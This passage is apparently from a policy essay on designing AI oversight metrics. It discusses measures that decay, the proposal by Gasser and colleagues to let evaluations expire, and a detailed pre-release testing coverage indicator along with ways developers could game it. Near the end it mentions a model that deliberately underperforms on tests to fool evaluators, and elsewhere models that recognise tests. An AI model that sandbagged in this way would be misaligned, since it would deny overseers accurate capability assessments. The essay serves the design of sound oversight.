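Prompts can also turn into pass marks. Manheim cites a British reading check that experts developed to find children who needed help. Officials soon used it to judge teachers. Prompts are still the better default for figures such as coverage and response times, where a poor result may have a good explanation. Pass marks suit simple duties, such as publishing a system card by launch day. They are harder to avoid for dangerous-capability thresholds, because the developer must decide whether to launch, so those tests need the most outside checking.

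### Should regulators expect their measures to fail?

All of these designs try to keep a measure useful for longer. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that oversight should be built on the assumption that its measures will fail anyway. Test results feed back into AI training, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone deciding to cheat. Gasser and his co-authors accept that better tests are necessary, but think a regulator who only replaces tests that no longer work will always be behind.

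They propose that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone confirms that it still works, and that several evaluators with different incentives use separate measures that constrain one another. Regulators should also watch for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, or test results that improve while real-world results don't. When a measure fails, the regulator should look for a replacement and also ask which of the measure's assumptions was wrong.

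The argument is strongest for tests of models, because developers can train on them and models can recognise them. It is weaker for process indicators such as the share of releases a developer tested, which a model can't train itself to raise. People can still game that figure by changing definitions or cutting corners, but better design can prevent some of that. Zou's pollution data are good evidence for building a better measure, because the gap disappeared where monitoring was daily. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six.

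Gasser and colleagues compare AI oversight to the Hubble telescope, which went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to check it were faulty. The example supports their view that someone must examine the measuring tools, but it supports better measurement at least as well, since an effective independent check before launch could have caught the error.

It is also hard to check whether an indicator still works when there are so few developers. If a regulator compared 12 companies' coverage with their safety results and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the indicator could be excellent or worthless. Reviewers would learn more by examining individual releases in detail. Expiry dates also have a drawback, because a company with a worsening trend would welcome a new measure that hid it.

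Even so, the two approaches fit together quite well. A regulator can adopt the best measure available and set a date to review it.

### One indicator in full

Coverage of pre-release testing is a good candidate for this treatment, because it is simple to state and easy to game. A full specification might look like this:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Definition | A release counts as tested if staff finished every dangerous-capability test on a published list, using the version they released, at least five working days beforehand. An abandoned test or a missing record means the release is untested. |
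| Denominator | Every new model that anyone outside its development team starts to use, including other employees. An update counts once the training added since the last full test exceeds 5% of the model's original training compute, or when the model gains a new kind of tool. The list comes from the computing cluster's records, not the test log. |
| Paired measure | Median expert hours per tested release, excluding time when only software was running. |
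| Random check | Every half-year, an outside assessor draws four of the releases reported as tested, checks their logs, and has a second team repeat the tests with twice the hours. The assessor also compares the list of releases with the cluster's records. |
| Rule for changes | The developer announces a change 90 days ahead with its reasons, and reports both versions of the figure for two periods. The definition expires after two years unless an independent reviewer renews it. |

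A developer with 20 releases, 17 of them fully tested in a median of 120 expert hours, would report "85%, 120 hours".

Two of these rules have precedents in older industries. The US Acid Rain Program treats missing pollution readings even more harshly. According to a guest on the podcast Resources Radio, if a plant's data become too patchy, the regulator fills the gaps with the recent maximum, so the plant doesn't gain by losing a bad reading. The precedent for the rule on changes is the nuclear industry's guideline on indicators, NEI (2001), which lists its revisions and the date they take effect.

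Manheim recommends trying to game a measure before adopting it. A developer might split a large update into ten small ones, but that fails because the 5% limit applies to all training since the last full test. Leaving internal models off the list also fails if they run on the company's own cluster, but a model on rented computers might escape notice. The developer could also assign 400 of its 500 technical staff to the "development team" and let them use an untested model for months. Limiting the team's size would help, though some projects really are large.

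Rushing the tests would raise coverage but lower the median hours. The developer could hide that drop by padding its timesheets, so the repeated tests would be the main safeguard. If all 20 releases count as tested but 5 had only superficial tests, a random draw of four includes at least one of the 5 about 72% of the time. If the second team recognises a superficial test only 60% of the time, the chance of catching the developer drops to about 49%. Deterring a developer that gains $20 million by rushing would then take a penalty of roughly $40 million, far more than SB-53 allows for one violation.

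Manheim also cautions against closing every loophole with a detailed instruction, because this takes away people's freedom to do the job well. A minimum of 30 hours for each type of risk would stop some rushed tests, but it would also make testers spend 30 hours on a risk they could rule out in five. Publishing the hours instead lets testers decide how long to spend on each risk.

Gaming is hardest to stop when every record is true. If the developer writes the list of tests, it can choose ones its models are likely to pass, and the assessor will find nothing wrong with the logs. An outside body could write part of the list, but it would have to keep up with models that the developer knows better. A model that deliberately underperformed on the tests could also fool both the developer and the outside body.
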